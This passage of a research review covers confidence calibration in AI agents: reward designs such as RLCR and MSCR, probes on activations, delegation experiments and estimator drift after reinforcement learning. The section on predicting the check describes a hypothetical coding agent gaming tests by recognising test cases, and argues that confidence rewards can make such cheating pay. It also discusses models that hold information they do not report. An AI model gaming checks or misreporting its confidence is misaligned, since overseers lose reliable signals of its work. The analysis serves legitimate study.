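Xuan and colleagues suggest that a search engine nearly always returns something, and the agent mistakes finding text for finding the answer. A code interpreter returns error messages when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the subject may also have mattered, since the search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics. The table doesn't show whether the model could tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, because a model that became less confident about all its answers would look the same. Even after training with code, the model was almost 90% confident in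 its wrong answers.

They then trained search agents with a version of the RLCR reward that puts an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the Brier penalty:

$$R = y - \lambda(q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $q$ is the stated confidence, and RLCR is the case $\lambda = 1$. The paper's own design, the margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR), gives a correct answer $1 + \beta_1(1 - (1-q)^2)$ and a wrong answer $-\beta_2 q^2$, so correct answers receive at least 1 and wrong answers at most 0.

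| Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Natural Questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, SimpleQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 34.8% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Brier, $\lambda = 1$ | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 | 21.2% | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Brier, $\lambda = 1/3$ | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.68 | 35.8% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| MSCR | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 36.6% | 0.19 | 0.76 |

With the full Brier penalty, the agent had by far the best calibration and discrimination but lost about half its accuracy on Natural Questions. The reward for a correct answer is $1 - \lambda + 2\lambda q$ higher than for a wrong one, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and $q$ is the agent's stated probability of success. An agent that states 0% therefore gets no extra reward for being right when $\lambda = 1$, but gets two thirds of a point when $\lambda = 1/3$. However, a 7-billion-parameter model trained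 with the full penalty gained 4 points of accuracy on Natural Questions, though it lost 16 on SimpleQA.

If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ both equal $\beta$, MSCR is the weighted Brier reward with $\lambda = \beta/(1+\beta)$, multiplied by a constant, so the similar results in the last two rows are unsurprising. The important choice seems to be how much to reward a correct answer compared with accurate confidence. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ differ, MSCR isn't a proper scoring rule.

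In the 3-billion-parameter model, ECE and the Brier score were almost identical after training with any of the three confidence rewards. This happens when a model states only confidence values close to 0% or 100%, so these agents were probably giving almost yes-or-no answers about their success.

MSCR lowered ECE in all three models tested when a live search service replaced the fixed collection of Wikipedia pages, but AUROC fell in two of them. With code, MSCR lowered ECE on MATH-500 from 0.15 to 0.06, but ECE stayed above 0.5 on the harder AIME problems.

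### Predicting the check instead of the task

All these methods compare an agent's confidence with the result of an automatic check. An agent that learns perfectly from them states its chance of passing the check, whatever the prompt asks for. In ALFWorld, this is nearly the same as its chance of completing the task, because the simulator tracks where every object is. In software and database work, the two probabilities can differ widely.

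METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often software maintainers would accept code that passes automated tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI agents. About half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests wouldn't have been accepted, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. The maintainers rejected some for poor style, which the tests don't measure, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The agents had no chance to revise their work, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejected share may be smaller for current agents.

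If half of the changes that pass the tests are acceptable and none of the failing ones are, an agent that correctly estimates a 60% chance of passing has only a 30% chance of producing an acceptable change. Scoring its confidence against the test results would not correct the gap between these two probabilities.

A check can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests written for one code change can fail other valid solutions. Xuan and colleagues' search agents earned credit only for an exact match with the reference answer, so a correct answer in different words could count as a mistake.

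Database benchmarks can mark correct queries as wrong and wrong queries as correct. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev. Those examples come from the BIRD development set, one of the five benchmarks in the RefGRPO experiments. In one example, the question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten, so a correct query may fail the check and one that repeats the mistake will pass. When Jin and colleagues corrected a sample of 100 examples, one agent's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. If that agent had been calibrated to the original labels, it would have been underconfident by 19 percentage points.

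The problem is worse when an agent can pass the check without doing the task. Suppose a coding agent can properly solve 40% of its tasks. On the rest, it writes code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs, which passes the check 90% of the time. The agent then passes 94% of the checks overall. Under a proper scoring rule, its best policy is to state an average confidence of 94%, although it properly solves only 40% of the tasks.

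Scoring confidence can even make cheating more attractive, because RLCR gives higher rewards to methods with predictable results. Suppose honest work passes 60% of the time, the agent can't tell which attempts will pass, and a trick always passes. Switching to the trick raises the average reward by 0.40 under an ordinary reward of 1 for passing, but by 0.64 under RLCR, where honest work averages only 0.36.

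Developers can correct an agent's average confidence by having experts review a sample of its work and adjusting its stated probabilities to match the success rate they find. But if the agent gives the same confidence to real solutions and to tricks that pass the task's checks, both will still have the same probability after the adjustment.

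## Whether models know more about their chances than they say

An overconfident model may have no information about which of its attempts will fail, or it may have that information and not report it. The evidence suggests both are partly true. A model's activations often predict its success better than its stated confidence does. However, some of the information in those activations may reflect how hard the question looks, and models make limited use of that information when they decide what to do.

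### Not knowing and not reporting

Suppose two models each state a 90% chance of success on every task but complete only half of them. In the first model, the activations differ between attempts that will succeed and attempts that will fail. A developer can extract this information by training the model to report it or by using a separate program to read the activations. The second model's activations show no such difference, so the best it can do is state 50% every time. To predict individual outcomes better, it needs better ways to check its work, such as tests it can run.

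ECE can't distinguish these models, because a program fitted to past results would have a low ECE on both just by learning the average success rate. Evidence that a model has information it doesn't report has to come from discrimination, which is how well a signal separates successes from failures. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence, an internal signal and agreement among repeated answers all had ECEs of about 0.04, but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence.

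In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to forecast with reinforcement learning. They compared the model's stated confidence with a confidence that a program read from its activations. The ECE was 0.044 for the activations and 0.093 for the stated confidence. They conclude that the activations contain a well-calibrated confidence that the model distorts when it writes a number. But the stated confidence ranked the forecasts just as well, with an AUROC of 0.756 for the activations and 0.758 for the stated confidence. Stated confidences above 50% were too high. For example, forecasts stated at 93% were right 70% of the time. Anyone with a record of past results could correct this without looking inside the model.

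Two GLM models that the researchers left unchanged did seem to have information about their chances that they didn't report. Predictions from their activations had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78, compared with 0.67 and 0.69 for their stated confidence. In some cases, though, the reasoning that the program read already contained the answer or a probability. Without those cases, the advantage was statistically significant only in GLM-4.5-Air.

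### Linear probes

The program that reads the activations is usually a linear probe. At each layer and position, a model's activation is a list of thousands of numbers, $h$. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers leave the model unchanged and use examples with known outcomes to choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, so that the score is high when the model succeeds.

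Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest versions. Their $w$ is the average activation on questions the model answered correctly minus the average on questions it got wrong. They took the activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. They fitted probes for six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia questions, then tested the probes on other subjects. They compared the probes with each model's stated confidence and with a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question, produced by an unrelated OpenAI model. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over the six models.

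| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

On trivia, the text of the question predicted success slightly better than the activations did, so the probe's accuracy there may not reflect anything particular to the model. The probe's advantage on other factual questions is better evidence that the activations contain something more general. But this could be the subject's fame, which would predict almost any model's success. In Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Darwin and Einstein.

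Stated confidence was also a weak baseline for the probe in some models. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of almost exactly 0.50 on four of the six tests, as it would if the model nearly always stated the same number. But on simple arithmetic, the stated confidence of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a higher AUROC than the probe (0.91 versus 0.84).

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a question's general difficulty from its difficulty for a particular model. They used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems with difficulty scores based on students' results. Probes applied to a model's activations before it answered predicted difficulty for students better (rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). But a probe fitted to the model's own results predicted its failures better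 than the student-based difficulty scores did, so the activations contained information beyond general difficulty.

Success became harder to predict when a model reasoned for longer. As GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, its success rate on mathematics rose from 87% to 92%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may have remained in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The result may also depend on random choices the model makes after reading the question.

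### Probes on working agents

An agent's activations during a task can also reflect how the work is going. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested three open coding models on tasks in a Bash command line, an SQL database and Python, with up to ten turns per task. Its main probe predicted whether an attempt would succeed from the average of the final-layer activations at the end of each action, excluding the submit command. The paper compared this probe with the average token probability and with HTC, which uses 48 features to summarise how token probabilities change over an attempt. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

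| | Token probability | HTC | Probe on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| SQL | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Python | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The probe beat both alternatives in eight of the nine combinations of model and environment. However, Mammen and colleagues didn't ask the agents for their confidence, so the results don't show that the agents had information they failed to report. They also didn't compare the probe with a classifier that saw only the task description.

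Each agent attempted each task once, so a probe that recognised only which tasks were easy could have produced these results. Ruling this out would require several attempts at the same task, as in Hathidara's within-task comparisons.

### Whether the model uses the information

Even a probe that predicts success perfectly doesn't show that the model uses the same information. For example, a model may represent how obscure a person is because this helps it interpret the question, without this affecting its stated confidence. The model also has no access to the probe's weights, which come from the researchers' labelled outcomes. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) similarly distinguishes detecting an error from predicting what the model will do. Its probes could detect that a model was working from a corrupted intermediate step when the model's stated confidence didn't reflect this.

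To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Kumaran and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, and altering its activations raised or lowered its abstention rate. The model acted on its confidence, but its activations didn't contain much hidden knowledge about which answers were right. A probe on them predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, about the same as the 0.62 for token confidence, and neither was very accurate. Any further information about correctness in the activations didn't help predict when the model would abstain.

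Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that overconfidence is a failure to report information the model already has. In Qwen2.5-7B, one linear probe explained up to 55% of the variation in how often the model answered a question correctly, and another explained up to 85% of the variation in its stated confidence. The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular. Miao and Ungar interpret this as a sign that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately.

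The angle is weak evidence for this, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give similar scores if the features they measure tend to rise and fall together.

Their experiments that changed the stated confidence are more informative. They added a fixed pattern to Mistral-7B's activations, which moved its average stated confidence on mathematics from 23% to 99%. They then used one probe to estimate the chance of success and pushed the stated confidence towards that estimate, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The improvement shows the estimate was useful, but a program could display the probe's estimate to the user without changing what the model writes.

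### Letting a teammate answer

A model's choices can show whether it uses an internal signal of confidence, even if no one asks it for a probability. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted this idea from experiments in which animals could decline difficult trials. In the Delegate Game, a model first saw 50 practice questions and how well a simulated teammate had done on them. It then chose whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. A model with a useful sense of its own confidence should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

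Ackerman tested 17 models on scientific reasoning and factual questions, and compared their choices about whether to delegate each question with their results when they had to answer every one. A model could delegate sensibly just by noticing that a question was long or about an obscure topic. Ackerman therefore measured the partial correlation between choices and results, which is the relationship that remains after accounting for features such as topic, question length and human difficulty ratings.

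The largest partial correlation between delegation and being wrong was about 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the variation left unexplained by the surface features. Comparing delegation with correctness is a demanding test, because a model's choices can follow its internal signal closely even if that signal is inaccurate. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also compared choices with how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible answers. That correlation reached nearly 0.5, which corresponds to about a quarter of the remaining variation. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

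Surface cues often predicted the models' choices at least as well as these measures of confidence, and the models often responded to them wrongly. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with questions the models were good at. For example, several models delegated more when a factual question asked for a number, although they answered such questions better than average.

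Some models also rarely delegated, even when the teammate had answered every practice question correctly. OpenAI's models were biased towards answering themselves in almost every test, which Ackerman attributes partly to post-training. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with a teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Barkan and colleagues found that models' contract choices followed their stated confidence, which is compatible with these results because a model can act consistently on a poor estimate.

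### Confidence estimators after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make a confidence estimator unreliable if it was fitted to an earlier version of the agent. In *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-3B before and after Search-R1 training, which rewards an agent for answering questions correctly with a search engine. They fitted estimators to about 1,500 attempts per dataset by the original model, then applied them unchanged to the trained agent. The table averages the results over four sets of factual questions, with arrows running from the original model to the trained agent.

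| Estimator | Main source of information | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPS | Response of activations to small changes | 0.73 → 0.44 | 0.03 → 0.26 |
| MICE, random forest | Predictions at intermediate layers | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.04 → 0.07 |
| MICE, logistic regression | Predictions at intermediate layers | 0.73 → 0.63 | 0.03 → 0.14 |
| HTC | Patterns over the whole attempt | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.03 → 0.22 |
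| DACA | Agreement with the original model | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.32 → 0.15 |
| P(Sufficient) | Whether the agent has enough information | 0.66 → 0.65 | 0.60 → 0.49 |

The four estimators that were best on the original model all did much worse on the trained agent. CCPS even tended to rank the agent's failures above its successes. DACA and P(Sufficient), which depend less on the details of an attempt, were weaker at separating successes from failures on the original model but got only slightly worse.

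To find the cause, Ren and colleagues selected questions from a fifth dataset where the original model and the trained agent had the same search results and gave the same answer. The AUROCs of CCPS and the two versions of MICE were still 0.09 to 0.13 lower for the trained agent. Replacing the agent's reasoning with the original model's recovered about half of this loss for MICE but only 11% for CCPS. Changes in how the agent reasons therefore explain part of the loss, and changes in the network's activations may explain some of the rest.

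These results don't show that reinforcement learning removed information about success, because none of the estimators in the table was refitted to the trained agent. Sarfati and colleagues fitted new probes to Qwen3-8B before and after training with DCPO, which rewards answers and confidence separately. On competition mathematics, the probe's AUROC was 0.89 before training and 0.93 after it. The best alternative, based on token probabilities, rose from 0.75 to 0.87. The information was therefore still present after training, and the token probabilities reflected more of it than before. But DCPO scores confidence directly, so this experiment doesn't show what an outcome-only reward would do.

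Ren and colleagues found that one signal, the stability of the agent's answer, remained useful. They kept the agent's searches and reasoning fixed, sampled five short final answers and measured how much the answers agreed. Agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 before and after reinforcement learning. Sampling the extra answers increased token use by less than 1%.

The method, StaR-TTA, combines stability with activations and statistics about the attempt. It learns from the original model's labelled attempts, then adjusts its scores using the trained agent's unlabelled attempts. On the trained agent, its AUROC averaged 0.72 and its ECE 0.07. Most of the improvement came from including stability. A simple formula using only the stability measures had an AUROC of 0.68, better than every estimator in the table, and the full method without the final adjustment reached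 0.70.

Stability across repeated attempts is easy to measure for short factual answers, which a program can compare directly. Two software patches can look different and both work, so an agent that writes code would need another way to compare its attempts, such as running them on the same inputs. Stability also doesn't guarantee correctness, since an agent can give the same wrong answer five times.

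### Correcting confidence after training

If the main problem is that a model reports its chances of success badly, a developer can correct its confidence after training. A separate estimator doesn't change the model's answers, so it can't reduce accuracy or encourage deliberate failure, as a badly designed reward can. It may also distinguish successes from failures better than confidence trained into the model, as Damani and colleagues' separate classifiers did on familiar mathematics.

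The main drawback of a probe is that it may stop working if reinforcement learning continues after a developer fits it, so the developer should test it on new outcomes after every update. An estimator can look reliable on old attempts but rank new ones almost at random. Scoring confidence during training avoids some of this problem, but only while the scoring continues.

A probe also needs access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally give their customers. Customers can still recalibrate the model's stated confidence against their own records, or sample several answers and measure how often they agree. But a correction made outside the model doesn't affect when the agent stops or asks for help, unless the developer feeds the corrected estimate back to the agent or lets a supervising program act on it.
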